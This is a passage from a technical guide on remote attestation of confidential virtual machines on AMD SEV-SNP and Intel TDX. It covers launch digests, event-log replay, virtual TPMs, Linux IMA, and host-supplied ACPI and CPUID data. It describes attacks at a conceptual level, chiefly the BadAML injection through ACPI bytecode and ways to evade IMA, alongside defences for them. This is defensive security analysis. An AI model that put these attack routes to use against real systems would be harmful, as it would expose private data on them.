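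The guest can also hash its kernel after launch and record the result in a runtime register, as Google's TDX guests do. SEV-SNP has no such registers in hardware, so its guests use a virtual TPM instead. Berrangé favours this approach because the same boot process then works on physical machines, ordinary virtual machines and confidential ones.

| Method | Cost at launch | When the kernel or a setting changes | Flexibility |
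|---|---|---|---|
| Hash table with separate files | One more page for the secure processor; the firmware hashes the files | New reference value | Any combination of files, each with its own value |
| Hash table with a UKI | The same | Rebuilt image and new reference value | Settings fixed when the image is built |
| IGVM file that contains the kernel | The secure processor hashes every kernel and initrd page | Rebuilt file and new reference value | One file can serve several platforms |
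| Minimal firmware | Fewer firmware pages to hash | Depends on how the firmware checks the kernel | Supports fewer ways to boot |
| Runtime registers | Nothing extra before launch; guest software hashes the kernel during boot | Launch measurement unchanged; register values change | The guest can choose its kernel |

### Recomputing the digest of the 64 GiB guest

A verifier who has the firmware, kernel and initrd files can compute the reference value with VirTEE's *sev-snp-measure*, which needs no AMD hardware. For the running example, with eight virtual processors, the command might be:

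    sev-snp-measure --mode snp \
      --ovmf firmware.fd --kernel vmlinuz --initrd initrd.img \
      --append "console=ttyS0 loglevel=7" \
      --vcpus 8 --vcpu-type EPYC-v4 --guest-features 0x21

The tool adds the firmware to the measurement first, then the page with the three file hashes, then the starting state of each processor.

The last option in the command, which sets the feature switches in each processor's starting state, is easy to get wrong. Linux hosts before version 6.6 always used 0x1, which turns on SEV-SNP alone. From 6.6, Linux also enables DebugSwap by default, and the value becomes 0x21. VirTEE's documentation gives 0x1 as the default in one place and 0x21 in another, so it is safer to state the value explicitly. Upgrading the host's kernel can change this setting, and therefore the guest's digest, even if the guest's software stays the same.

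If the operator changes `loglevel=7` to `loglevel=6`, the command line's SHA-256 hash changes. This alters 32 bytes of the table, and every step of the digest differs from that point on. An extra space between the two options would have the same effect. If the operator then restores the old command line and gives the guest 16 processors, the digest matches the original until the tool reaches the ninth processor's state.

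| Change | Stage at which the digest first differs |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt firmware with different bytes | Firmware |
| One option added to the command line | File hashes |
| A new kernel or initrd | File hashes |
| 8 processors become 16 | Processor states |
| Another processor model | Processor states |
| DebugSwap turned on | Processor states |

To find which of these changes caused a mismatch, the verifier has to guess a configuration, recompute the measurement and compare. This is quick for processor counts and models because a cloud offers a limited number of machine types. If the measurement computed for 16 processors matches, the operator has resized the machine and the boot software is the same.

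A changed command line is harder to trace, since the number of possible strings has no practical limit. The verifier has to get the exact text from the operator and read it. The option `loglevel=6` only changes how many messages the kernel prints, but `init=` selects the first program Linux starts from the root filesystem, so it could bypass the service's normal startup checks.

The tool can also stop after the firmware stage and print an intermediate digest. Another machine can finish the calculation from that digest without the current firmware file. This is useful for minor updates, but a verifier who accepts an intermediate digest from the operator is trusting the operator about the firmware, including whether it checks the kernel.

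### Firmware that the cloud provider supplies

Measured direct boot assumes the guest's owner can choose the firmware. Wilke and Scopelliti found in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not allow this on their confidential VMs, so SNPGuard's full procedure didn't work on those clouds. If the provider chooses the firmware, the customer has to find out what it contains.

VPSBG publishes the firmware for its measured boot along with build instructions. The instructions specify the source version, the compiler and the build directory, because some modules include file paths in the binary. They also replace the embedded GRUB with an empty file, since GRUB would vary between build machines and this boot path never uses it. A customer who follows the instructions should get a 4 MiB file whose SHA-256 hash begins with e4ac90be.

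A matching rebuild shows that the published source produced the binary. Customers can then check that source for the code that compares the hashes, and run sev-snp-measure on the binary. VPSBG says it intends to give at least seven days' notice of a firmware change and to apply it only when the customer reboots. Customers need the notice because new firmware invalidates every reference value computed from the old one.

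Google signs its firmware measurements instead. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that Intel's certificates authenticate the hardware but do not show that the guest runs genuine Google firmware. Google therefore publishes signed statements of the expected measurements, called launch endorsements. To check an SEV-SNP guest, according to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, the verifier uses the measurement in the report as a file name to download the matching endorsement from a public storage bucket, and must then check Google's signature on it.

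An endorsement is good evidence that no intruder without the signing key has replaced the firmware on one of Google's machines. It gives little protection against Google itself, which runs the host, writes the firmware and signs the measurement. A customer on the Google Cloud Community forum complained that the firmware is closed source, so the signature shows only that a release is official. The complaint is fair for anyone who doesn't want to trust the cloud provider, since a reproducible build from public source would let outsiders examine what the firmware does. Neither the signature nor a reproducible build of the firmware covers the kernel on Google's SEV-SNP machines, where the launch digest stops at the firmware.

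QEMU's developers are working on a way for customers to bring their own firmware to such a cloud. QEMU's documentation describes a device, vm-launch-update, through which a running guest gives the host a new IGVM file containing its own firmware, kernel, initrd and command line. When the guest resets, the host rebuilds it from that file. On SEV-SNP the new contents determine the launch digest, so the customer could calculate the whole digest in advance. The device works only if the provider started the guest from an IGVM file. The patch series, Patchew's *Introducing guest driven VM launch update mechanism (BYOF interface)*, reached its sixth version in August 2026.

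## Replaying event logs against runtime registers

A guest whose launch measurement stops at the firmware can keep measuring itself after launch. The firmware hashes the bootloader, extends a runtime register with the digest, and then runs the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel. This practice, called measured boot, records each component but doesn't block any of them. The firmware will still start a malicious bootloader, but the bootloader can't remove its own digest from the register afterwards.

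In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) divide attestation into four levels: the physical platform, the firmware, the guest's kernel, and the rest of the guest's software. They write that basic attestation of confidential VMs mostly covers only the first two. Runtime registers can extend attestation to the kernel and some of the software above it. A TDX register holds only 48 bytes, so the verifier also needs the event log, which lists what went into the registers. The guest sends the log, which has no signature of its own.

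### Which events go into which register

Runtime registers are modeled on the TPM, a security chip with 24 registers called PCRs. Firmware uses PCRs 0 to 7, and the operating system can use 8 to 15. UEFI, the standard for PC firmware, maps these PCRs to TDX's registers so that boot software written for a TPM can record the same events on TDX. The table below combines that mapping, from Intel's *TdxMeasurementLib header file* (2025), with the PCR contents listed in UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*.

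| PCR | Main contents on Linux | TDX register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code | MRTD |
| 1 | Platform configuration | RTMR[0] |
| 2, 3 | Additional firmware drivers and their settings | RTMR[1] |
| 4 | Bootloader, and any kernel that the firmware starts as an EFI program | RTMR[1] |
| 5 | Partition table and bootloader settings | RTMR[1] |
| 7 | Secure Boot state and keys | RTMR[0] |
| 8 | GRUB's commands and the kernel command line | RTMR[2] |
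| 9 | Files that GRUB reads, including the kernel | RTMR[2] |
| 10 | Files that Linux measures while running | RTMR[2] |
| 11 | Parts of a unified kernel image (UKI) | RTMR[2] |
| 12 | Command lines and credentials passed to a UKI | RTMR[2] |

The host's ACPI tables also go into RTMR[0]. The container platform dstack uses RTMR[3], which has no PCR counterpart, to record which application it runs.

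*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) places the measurements of the kernel, initrd and boot parameters in RTMR[1], while Google Cloud places those of the kernel and command line in RTMR[2]. The difference probably comes from the boot route. Firmware that starts the kernel directly records it as an EFI program, which belongs to PCR 4 and so maps to RTMR[1]. GRUB reads the kernel as a file, which belongs to PCR 9 and so maps to RTMR[2]. A verifier therefore has to know the boot route to find the kernel's digest.

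Since version 6.16, Linux has exposed TDX's registers to programs as files. According to the Linux kernel (2025) documentation, reading one of these files returns the register's current value, and writing 48 bytes to it extends the register. The write doesn't include a description of the event, so a program that uses RTMR[3] has to keep its own log.

### A virtual TPM inside an SEV-SNP guest

SEV-SNP lacks runtime registers, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Proof of Cloud*. A virtual TPM can replace them only if the rest of the guest's software can't tamper with its memory. SEV-SNP's privilege levels make this possible by dividing one guest into layers. Wilke and Scopelliti describe running a virtual TPM in a more privileged layer than the operating system.

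Coconut SVSM is an open-source program that works this way. *Updates on Coconut SVSM* (FOSDEM, 2025) shows a design in which it runs at level 0, the most privileged, and starts the OVMF firmware and Linux at level 2. The launch measurement covers both Coconut and OVMF. Coconut's virtual TPM holds the PCRs for everything that starts later. The virtual TPM keeps no state when the guest shuts down, so it starts with new keys each time.

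The launch measurement doesn't identify those keys. As Ruocco explains in a talk on virtual TPMs, two of them with different keys produce the same launch digest. An operator could therefore show a user a genuine attestation report together with PCR values signed by some other TPM. The remedy is to put the virtual TPM's public key, or a hash of it, in REPORT_DATA. The verifier then makes these checks:

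1. The attestation report has a valid AMD signature, and its launch measurement matches a reference value for firmware that includes the virtual TPM.
2. The report's privilege level is 0.
3. REPORT_DATA matches the virtual TPM's public key.
4. That key signed the PCR values, together with a random number that the verifier has just sent.

The second check is needed because a compromised Linux kernel at level 2 can also request a report and put a fake TPM's key in REPORT_DATA. The signature and launch measurement would both be correct. But a guest layer can't request a report for a level more privileged than its own, so a verifier can detect the fake by checking the level field.

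*vTPM based SEV-SNP attestation for Azure Confidential VMs*, the documentation for a software library, describes a similar link in Microsoft's Azure. The report contains a hash of data that includes the virtual TPM's key, and the signed PCR values, called a quote, provide freshness.

A kernel recorded in a virtual TPM counts here as bound, because AMD's hardware signs the launch measurement and the key hash, while the virtual TPM signs the PCRs. If the virtual TPM runs in the host, even this link is missing, and Rezabek and colleagues note that a compromised host can undermine such a TPM. Google Cloud's list of inputs to the SEV-SNP launch digest doesn't mention a virtual TPM, so the PCRs on its confidential VMs are weak evidence for a user who doesn't trust Google.

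### Replaying a log of three events

An entry in the event log has a register number, an event type, a digest, and some data that usually describes the event. The verifier can't trust any of it at first. The appraisal goes as follows:

1. Check the signature and freshness of the report or quote, and take the register values from it.
2. Set a working copy of each register to zero.
3. Go through the log in order, and extend the working copy of each entry's register with that entry's digest.
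4. Compare the results with the signed values, and stop if any of them differ.
5. Compare each event's digest with reference values, and check that every expected event is present.

Suppose the company in the running example moves its model server to a TDX guest, whose bootloader records the kernel, command line and initrd in RTMR[2]. Write k, c and i for their digests and H for SHA-384. The register goes through these values:

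    R1 = H(0 ‖ k)
    R2 = H(R1 ‖ c)
    R3 = H(R2 ‖ i)

The hardware signs R3. The table shows what happens when someone tampers with the log or the guest. A prime marks a changed item, and S′ is H(H(H(0 ‖ k′) ‖ c) ‖ i), the value after the guest boots a different kernel.

| Case | Log sent | Replay gives | Signed value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | k, c, i | R3 | R3 | Match |
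| Entry removed | k, i | H(R1 ‖ i) | R3 | Mismatch |
| Entries reordered | c, k, i | H(H(H(0 ‖ c) ‖ k) ‖ i) | R3 | Mismatch |
| Entry altered | k, c′, i | H(H(R1 ‖ c′) ‖ i) | R3 | Mismatch |
| Different kernel, false log | k, c, i | R3 | S′ | Mismatch |
| Different kernel, true log | k′, c, i | S′ | S′ | Match, but k′ has no reference value |

In the last row, the operator has booted a kernel that copies prompts and has sent an accurate log of the boot, so replay succeeds. A match proves only that the log lists the digests that went into the register, so a verifier who stopped at step 4 would accept the guest.

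The verifier can't tell from a mismatch which log entry is wrong. Replay also can't detect reordering of events across registers, because each register records only its own sequence. If the log lists an RTMR[1] event immediately before an RTMR[2] event, swapping them changes neither register's replayed value.

Some mismatches have innocent causes. A virtual TPM may keep separate sets of PCRs for SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-384, and Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service, warns users to choose the set that matches the log. The log can also run out of space, and firmware may then extend the register without recording the event. The firmware source hosted by QEMU includes a flag for a truncated log. According to the Linux kernel's *TPM Event Log* documentation, Linux copies the firmware's log shortly before taking control of the machine, so the copy misses the events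 that the handover generates. Replay fails unless the verifier gets those events from another source.

Events may also be split across several logs. Lacko and Švenda (*TPMSpy*, 2026) placed a recorder between virtual machines and an emulated TPM to compare the commands the TPM received with the logs. They booted Linux 1,000 times for each version of systemd they tested, from 245 to 258. Systemd is the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions. The firmware's log agreed with the recordings, but some of systemd's later measurements were in a second file, and the kernel's file measurements were in a third. Replaying only the firmware's log against PCRs 10, 11 or 15 would therefore fail even on a healthy machine.

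TDX has a similar problem. In the Linux mailing-list thread *Unified Measurement Register ABI for TVMs*, Brucker (2024) asked whether the firmware's log would contain only events from before Linux started, with later events in separate files. In *Runtime measurement registers ABI*, Cedric Xing (2024) of Intel wanted a log format that every verifier could replay without application-specific knowledge. The format would specify what the kernel stores and hashes, and each application would define what its events meant.

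### Events that nobody logged

Lacko and Švenda distinguish a correct log from a complete one. If the guest runs a program without measuring it, neither the register nor the log changes, so the replay still matches. Their recorder can't detect the omission either, because the TPM never receives a command.

Configuration can cause omissions. systemd's *TPM2 PCR Measurements* explains that systemd by default makes its later measurements only if the machine booted through systemd-stub, the small loader inside a UKI. If GRUB starts the same software, those events are missing from the log. A verifier that only checks whether each log entry is acceptable won't detect this, so the policy also has to list the events that must appear.

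Even that list covers only the events the verifier expects. To conclude that nothing else ran unmeasured, the verifier has to know how the measured code behaves. For example, a missing container event shows that a recognised initrd started no container only if the verifier knows from the source that this initrd measures each container before starting it. Documentation can lag behind the code. Lacko and Švenda found that systemd's boot program already measured the kernel command line into PCR 8 in version 245, although the documentation first mentioned this in version 248. Version 251 moved the measurement to PCR 12.

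If the firmware never used a register, malicious software could wait until Linux is running and then extend the empty register with the digests of a genuine boot. Both the replay and the reference values would match. According to the UAPI Group, systemd guards against this by extending PCRs 0 to 7, 9 and 12 to 14 with the word "os-separator" when its programs first detect the TPM. Anything that later software adds comes after the separator. Lacko and Švenda describe how attackers have also reset some physical TPM chips without restarting the machine and measured parts of the system again.

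### Misleading descriptions and changed bytes

The register's value depends on the digest in each log entry, but that digest may not cover the entry's description. If it doesn't, a dishonest guest can label an unapproved kernel with the approved kernel's name, and replay will still succeed. The verifier should identify a component by its digest and treat the label as a hint.

For some events the description is the hashed data, so the verifier can check it. When systemd's boot program records a command line, it hashes the same UTF-16 text that it writes in the log, without the trailing zero bytes. The verifier can hash the text, compare the result with the digest and then read the options. A kernel or bootloader is too large to include in the log, so the verifier needs a list of known digests. Ordinary file hashes may not work for this list, because firmware measures EFI programs with the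 hash that Microsoft's Authenticode signatures use, which leaves out the signature.

A digest can be accurate even if the bytes it was computed from never ran. Suppose a bootloader reads the kernel from the virtual disk to hash it, then reads it again to start it. The host controls the disk, so it can return the approved kernel the first time and its own kernel the second. To prevent this, the bootloader has to copy the kernel into the guest's private memory once, then hash and run that copy. A buffer shared with the host is not enough, because the host can change its contents after the bootloader hashes them and before the kernel runs.

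After boot, Linux drops parts of program files from memory when it runs short and rereads them from disk when it needs them. The host can then supply different bytes for a file that the guest hashed hours earlier. Dm-verity, a Linux mechanism, addresses this by checking disk blocks against a hash tree as it reads them. Neither file hashing nor dm-verity covers changes that an attacker makes to a program already in memory.

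According to Intel, the guest doesn't measure an updated kernel until it reboots. Until then, the registers correctly show the old kernel, which is still running. A verifier who wants a security fix in place therefore has to require the new kernel's digest, even if the operator says the update is installed.

### Exact hashes and signing keys

Exact hashes make a strict policy, but every update changes them. If the company has three kernels, three initrds and four command lines in use, RTMR[2] in the example has 36 possible final values. A verifier with the event log needs reference values for only ten digests. It can also limit the combinations, for instance by refusing a new kernel with an old initrd.

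The alternative is to check who signed the software. PCR 7 records whether Secure Boot is on and which keys it accepts. Google Cloud's documentation says two images signed with the same key, under the same key hierarchy, give the same PCR 7 value, so a policy based on it still works after most kernel updates. PCR 4 changes with every new bootloader.

Checking the signer through PCR 7 is convenient but less precise, because the value also matches every older kernel signed with the same key, including any with known vulnerabilities. Secure Boot can block those kernels through its list of forbidden software, but PCR 7 also measures that list, so each addition changes the value. An operator who holds the key could also sign a kernel that copies prompts, and PCR 7 would stay the same. A signer-based policy is therefore better suited to a company checking its own machines than to a user checking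 that company's machines.

TDX verifiers can't compare PCR 7 directly, because UEFI's mapping combines it with PCR 1 in RTMR[0]. The final value of RTMR[0] therefore changes with the virtual hardware even if the Secure Boot keys stay the same. The verifier has to replay all the events logged for RTMR[0] and then pick out the Secure Boot events.

The UAPI Group says the values systemd-stub puts in PCR 11 for a unified kernel image (UKI) should be easy to calculate in advance, because they reflect only the fixed parts of the image. Whoever builds the UKI can publish the expected digests with each release. A verifier can then require one of those releases as well as the expected Secure Boot keys.

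### Measuring files with Linux IMA

Measured boot normally ends soon after Linux starts, well before the model server starts. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) then measures individual files. According to *PDRIMA* (2025), IMA hashes a file when a program opens or runs it, adds an entry to a list, and can extend a TPM register with the result. A policy selects the files by criteria such as path, owner and type of access. The register is PCR 10. Without a TPM, IMA can still keep the list, but no signed value protects it.

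The open-source program Keylime collects these lists with TPM quotes and checks them against a list of permitted hashes. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports a test in which IMA measured every executed file and every file the root user read. When the researchers ran a script that wasn't on the permitted list, Keylime detected it in under a second. After about three seconds, the other servers had cut their encrypted connections to the machine.

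This coverage produces a long log. Lacko and Švenda observe that IMA can generate hundreds of measurements, which may exceed the memory reserved for the firmware's log, so the kernel keeps them separately. A model server with large software libraries can generate many more. If it opens 5,000 measured files and each entry takes 150 bytes, the log reaches 750,000 bytes, while the register stays the same size. The verifier also needs a reference value for each file. Programs that start in parallel may open files in a different order on each boot, so the final value of PCR 10 is hard to predict.

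Exact hashes are especially fragile at this scale. Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* documentation says that any measured file missing from the permitted list puts the machine in a failed state. *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises experiments with Keylime and IMA by Ruffin and colleagues, in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms. The same researchers also identified five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade detection.

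Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, described some of the gaps to Linux developers in 2025. IMA normally measures an unchanged file only once per boot. If Keylime's policy ignores a directory, an attacker can run a program there and then move it elsewhere on the same filesystem. IMA treats it as the same file and adds no new entry. If an administrator replaces a vulnerable program while the machine is running, someone can start the old version again without IMA adding a new entry.

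Scripts matter more for an AI service because model servers often include a lot of Python. Wang found that when a user passes a script to an interpreter as an argument, a policy covering executed files measures only the interpreter. In the running example, `python server.py` would log the hash of Python but not of the code that handles the prompts. Measuring every file that root reads would catch the script if the server runs as root, but it would also add data files to the log. Recent kernels let an interpreter check whether it may run a script, and IMA can measure the script at that point, but each interpreter has to be modified to perform the check.

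IMA is part of the kernel, so any entries it adds after an attacker takes over the kernel are unreliable. The attacker can't erase digests that are already in PCR 10. If the attack began with an unapproved program on disk, and IMA measured it before the takeover, that entry remains as evidence. But an attacker who breaks in through a malformed network request may never create a file for IMA to measure. Once in control of the kernel, the attacker can run anything without logging it, or extend PCR 10 with the hashes of approved files that the guest never opened.

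## Checking ACPI tables, CPUID values and firmware variables supplied by the host

A confidential VM gets its memory size, processor count and list of available devices from the host. These values differ between machines, so a launch measurement that covered them all would need a separate reference value for each configuration. Platforms therefore leave most of this data out of the launch measurement, and the guest reads it during boot. An operator can boot exactly the published firmware, kernel and initrd and still choose much of the data they read.

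QEMU hosts supply most of the data through fw_cfg, the emulated device that also delivers the kernel in measured direct boot. The TDX column in the table below assumes firmware that hashes its configuration into RTMR[0], as OVMF and Google Cloud's firmware do.

| Data from the host | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| ACPI tables | Left to the guest | Measured in RTMR[0] |
| CPUID values | Filtered by the secure processor; contents not measured | Fixed or filtered by the TDX module; not measured |
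| Memory map | Left to the guest | Measured in RTMR[0], as part of the Hand-Off Block |
| Firmware variables | Measured if they are part of the firmware image; otherwise left to the guest | Secure Boot settings measured in RTMR[0] |
| Kernel, initrd and command line | Bound if the firmware checks the hash table | Measured in RTMR[1] or RTMR[2] |
| Boot order, machine descriptions and other small settings | Left to the guest | Depends on which items the firmware hashes |

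On SEV-SNP, a well-isolated virtual TPM can record much of what RTMR[0] records on TDX.

The hardware limits the damage from a false memory map. If the host lists memory that it never supplies, the guest stops when it tries to use that memory. If the host lists too little, the guest has less memory to use, and neither case exposes a private page. The firmware still has to check that the map doesn't overlap its own code and data. It also has to reject malformed input, because a bug in the code that reads the map would give the host a way to attack the guest.

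How much harm the small settings can do depends on the software that reads them. For example, systemd can import credentials, which are small pieces of service configuration, from fw_cfg and from the host's machine descriptions. To rule this out, a verifier has to check that the guest's systemd version and configuration ignore these credentials.

### Bytecode in the ACPI tables

ACPI, the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface, is the standard way for firmware to describe hardware to an operating system. Many ACPI tables contain only data, but others contain programs in a bytecode called AML, which the kernel interprets when it sets up a device or responds to a hardware event.

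AML programs can read and write memory because drivers control many devices through memory addresses. Meyer (2026) explains in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* that these programs can use any physical address, including those in the guest's private pages. This makes sense on a physical computer, where the manufacturer supplies both the firmware and the tables and could do as much damage with either. In a confidential VM, however, the untrusted host writes the tables, and the guest's kernel runs the programs in them.

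Memory encryption doesn't protect private pages from ACPI bytecode supplied by the host. It stops the host from reading those pages from outside the guest, but the bytecode runs inside the guest's kernel, which can read them normally.

*AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Black Hat Europe conference, showed an attack that uses this route. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) described the attack in full and demonstrated it on Linux and Windows. The host adds malicious bytecode to the tables it supplies at boot, and the firmware passes the tables to the kernel. The kernel then runs the bytecode, which changes guest code in private memory. According to Meyer, the Linux demonstration altered the initrd and gave the attacker an interactive session with full administrator rights. The operator in the running example could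 use such a session to read each prompt.

The attestation report stays valid throughout the attack. The launch digest on SEV-SNP doesn't cover the ACPI tables, so altering them doesn't change it. With measured direct boot, the firmware checks the initrd against the hash table, and the check passes because the bytecode modifies the copy in memory only afterwards. The attacker can then request genuine reports from inside the guest.

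Meyer, who works on Edgeless Systems' Contrast, describes a guest with a measured kernel and initrd and a root filesystem protected by dm-verity. These protections did not stop the attack, and a verifier could have checked the hash of every file in the guest without finding anything wrong.

BadAML needs only a host that can supply ACPI tables and a guest that runs their bytecode without restriction, whereas other attacks that Takekoshi and colleagues compare it with depended on a particular processor or operating system. The route isn't specific to QEMU either, since Azure has its own interfaces for passing configuration to a guest's firmware.

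### Tests on clouds and on Edgeless's own hosts

Takekoshi and colleagues evaluated a sandbox for AML that blocks access to private memory. They tested it on 18 configurations of confidential VMs from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, including Linux and Windows guests on SEV-SNP and TDX. The sandbox stopped the malicious accesses, and legitimate bytecode kept working.

The researchers didn't control the clouds' hosts, so they couldn't send an ACPI table from host to guest. Meyer says they instead loaded it from inside the guest, using a Linux feature for replacing ACPI tables during boot. They also left the initrd uncompressed and relied on memory addresses specific to their setup. Their test is therefore good evidence of what the bytecode can do once the kernel accepts it, but it doesn't show that each provider's host could deliver it.

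Edgeless also tested the delivery. Contrast runs on physical machines that its developers can control, so they had the host supply the malicious table and overwrote a test file in the guest's private memory. They also removed the dependence on fixed addresses. The test showed that the host can write to private memory, but it was not a ready-made attack on a customer's service, because they left the initrd uncompressed, as in the original work, and designed the test file to be easy to find.

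The Contrast advisory was published on 26 March 2026, more than a year after the Black Hat talk. According to Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, the advisory lists the SEV-SNP platforms as affected and the TDX platforms as unaffected, because OVMF hashes the ACPI tables into RTMR[0] on TDX. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914 · Go · Github.Com/Edgelesssys/Contrast* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10, with high impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability.

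CraftedSignal's *BadAML Injection Allows Arbitrary Code Execution in Confidential VMs* (2026) names 1.18.0 as the fixed version. An SEV-SNP user's verifier also has to stop accepting the reference values of older versions. Otherwise, the operator can boot an older version and run the attack.

As with other measured boot schemes, TDX records the malicious bytecode but doesn't block it. A verifier who checks only MRTD, or who ignores RTMR[0] because it varies between machines, doesn't benefit from that record.

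### Disabling, measuring or validating the tables

The simplest remedy is to build a kernel without ACPI support, or firmware that ignores the host's ACPI tables. Either one completely blocks attacks through those tables, but Meyer lists serious drawbacks. The guest can no longer rely on ACPI for an orderly shutdown, and it may fail to recognise additional processors, PCI devices and interrupt controllers. The model server in the running example could start with one processor and no GPU.

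Developers can avoid some of this by building fixed tables into the firmware, where the launch measurement covers them. The guest then can't use devices or other resources that the host adds dynamically, so Contrast couldn't use this approach. A company that always runs its model server on the same type of machine could accept the restriction more easily.

Measuring the tables keeps ACPI working and lets the host choose the configuration, but somebody has to decide which tables are acceptable. Takekoshi and colleagues ask who would audit tables from an untrusted cloud, and how. Edgeless considered two answers:

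- The verifier keeps a reference value for each permitted set of tables. QEMU generates the tables from the memory size, processor count and devices. With four memory sizes, three processor counts and three sets of devices, there could be 36 sets to audit. If a QEMU upgrade changed the tables, the verifier would need up to 72 while both versions were in use.
- The guest sends the tables themselves, and the verifier checks them against their measurement and then examines their contents. This would be easier to audit than a long list of hashes, but Contrast would have needed software to send the tables and work out what each workload's tables should contain. AML is also a full programming language, so reading an unfamiliar program may not reveal everything it can do.

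Edgeless rejected both because it wanted attestation to stay simple enough for customers to follow. SEV-SNP's lack of runtime registers was a further obstacle.

Edgeless also tried validating the tables in OVMF before the kernel reads them. The structured tables were easy to check against the ACPI specification. The prototype let the bytecode access only the few memory regions that Contrast's normal tables used, and it blocked instructions that load further tables. Edgeless abandoned the prototype because the rules became complicated and the list of regions needed maintenance. QEMU also supplies instructions for linking the tables, which could change a table after the firmware had validated it.

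### Confining the bytecode to shared memory

Contrast adopted the sandbox that Takekoshi and colleagues proposed. A confidential VM has private pages, which the processor encrypts, and shared pages, which it uses to exchange data with the host. Each time an AML program tries to read or write memory, the sandbox checks the page table and allows access only to shared pages. In Contrast's version, a blocked read returns zero and a blocked write has no effect.

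The kernel still runs bytecode supplied by the host, but that bytecode can reach only memory and devices that the host could already read or change from outside. When Edgeless repeated its attack with the sandbox enabled, the test file stayed unchanged. The developers now run the attack as an automatic test, which should reveal a later kernel change that breaks the protection.

The original Linux sandbox is 396 lines of C. The Windows version is 361 lines plus a five-byte patch to Microsoft's AML interpreter. Takekoshi and colleagues measured an overhead per memory access of 14.7 per cent on Linux and 75.8 per cent on Windows. They consider this negligible because AML makes few accesses, mostly at boot. If a Windows guest made 10,000 accesses of one microsecond each, the total time would rise from 10 to 17.6 milliseconds.

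Compatibility is a more serious question than speed. Takekoshi and colleagues report that legitimate bytecode accessed only unencrypted memory in their tests. However, Meyer says that the published sandbox includes exceptions that let AML read some firmware regions on Azure, and that Edgeless removed these exceptions because Contrast doesn't need them. Anyone adapting the sandbox for another cloud has to find out what that cloud's tables access and check whether any exception exposes private data.

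The remedies also differ in how a remote user can confirm them:

| Remedy | What the verifier has to check |
|---|---|
| Kernel without ACPI | A reference value that covers the kernel |
| Firmware that ignores or validates the host's tables | The launch measurement, against firmware known to do this |
| Measured tables | RTMR[0] or a virtual TPM's register, against approved tables |
| Sandbox in the kernel | A reference value for a kernel that includes it |

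The sandbox is therefore least convincing where evidence about the kernel is weak. On Google Cloud's SEV-SNP machines, for example, a user can't tell from the hardware's report alone whether the kernel confines AML.

### AMD's bulletin and the Linux patch

AMD published its advice as bulletin AMD-SB-3012 on 9 December 2024. AMD's index of bulletins, *Security is a Priority*, lists it as "QEMU Root Shell Access Vulnerability" without a CVE number, so a company that tracks security problems only by CVE number could miss it. Vulners' *QEMU Root Shell Access Vulnerability* (2024) describes the problem as unsafe ACPI data that lets a malicious host reach a root shell in the guest.

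The title is a little misleading, because fixing QEMU would not protect anyone. QEMU runs on the host, where a malicious operator can modify or replace it. The patch levels in the SEV-SNP report don't help either, because they cover AMD's firmware and the vulnerable code is in the guest.

According to Meyer, AMD recommends that guests either measure or sanitise the tables, and points to measured boot with a virtual TPM and to Coconut SVSM. Meyer objects that Coconut isn't yet ready for production, that clouds don't generally offer it, and that customers can't bring their own firmware. Unlike a sandbox, AMD's approach would let a verifier see which tables the guest received, but in mid-2026 Meyer had no practical way to use it on AMD machines.

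Contrast's sandbox is a patch that Edgeless applies to its own kernel. In April 2026, Foing proposed a similar check for the main Linux kernel in *ACPI: block AML access to confidential VM private memory*, covering both SEV-SNP and TDX guests. The 134-line patch returns an error when AML tries to access a private page, and also denies access if it can't determine whether a page is private. A recent version number doesn't show that a kernel includes this check, so a verifier has to look for it, or an equivalent one, in the source of the particular kernel she accepts.

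The sandbox only covers memory that AML programs try to access. The host can still put false information in the structured tables, for example by describing a device that doesn't exist. The guest's drivers have to treat such devices as hostile, as they do with the devices and interrupts that the host controls after boot. An audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing also reported a problem with ACPI tables.

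### CPUID values

Software uses the CPUID instruction to find out which features a processor has. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can intercept the instruction and return any values it likes. This is useful for moving a guest between different processors, but false values can also break the guest's security. For instance, if the host understated the space needed to save a program's registers, the kernel might reserve too little memory and overwrite other data.

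An SEV-SNP guest can read CPUID values from the CPUID page, which the secure processor checks instead of hashing. The processor rejects a page that breaks its policy, which is meant to stop the host from claiming features the chip lacks or supplying unsafe values.

Roth (2022), in *virt: sevguest: Add documentation for SEV-SNP CPUID Enforcement*, explains why the host can't simply avoid the check:

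- The guest gets the page's address from its firmware or bootloader, which Roth assumes the measurement covers.
- If the host supplies the values in an ordinary page instead, the launch measurement changes.
- The page is encrypted and the guest's ownership of it is recorded in hardware. If the host writes to it later, the guest sees garbage, and if the host swaps the page, the guest gets an exception.

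These protections work only if the kernel uses the checked values at every stage of boot. Roth warns that otherwise attestation can't rule out that the kernel received a false answer. For example, early kernel code might query the host directly before it has found the CPUID page. The launch measurement identifies the kernel but doesn't show where its CPUID values came from, so the verifier has to rely on a review of the source code.

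The host can also legitimately hide a processor feature so that guests see the same features on different generations of hardware. Hiding vector instructions would probably just slow the model server down, but hiding a security feature could be worse, since a kernel may enable a defence only when CPUID lists that feature.

A guest's owner can close this gap by adding a check to the initrd that compares the important CPUID values with a fixed list and stops the boot if any are missing. If the measurement covers the initrd, those values then count as bound. However, the guest will not start on some otherwise suitable hardware.

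On TDX, the TDX module answers most CPUID requests. It fixes some values, takes others from the processor, and lets the host configure a limited set when it creates the guest. The host passes its choices in the same 1,024-byte structure that contains the debug attribute. The module rejects settings outside the permitted set, but the report doesn't include the resulting CPUID values. It does include related fields, such as one that shows which extended processor states the guest may use.

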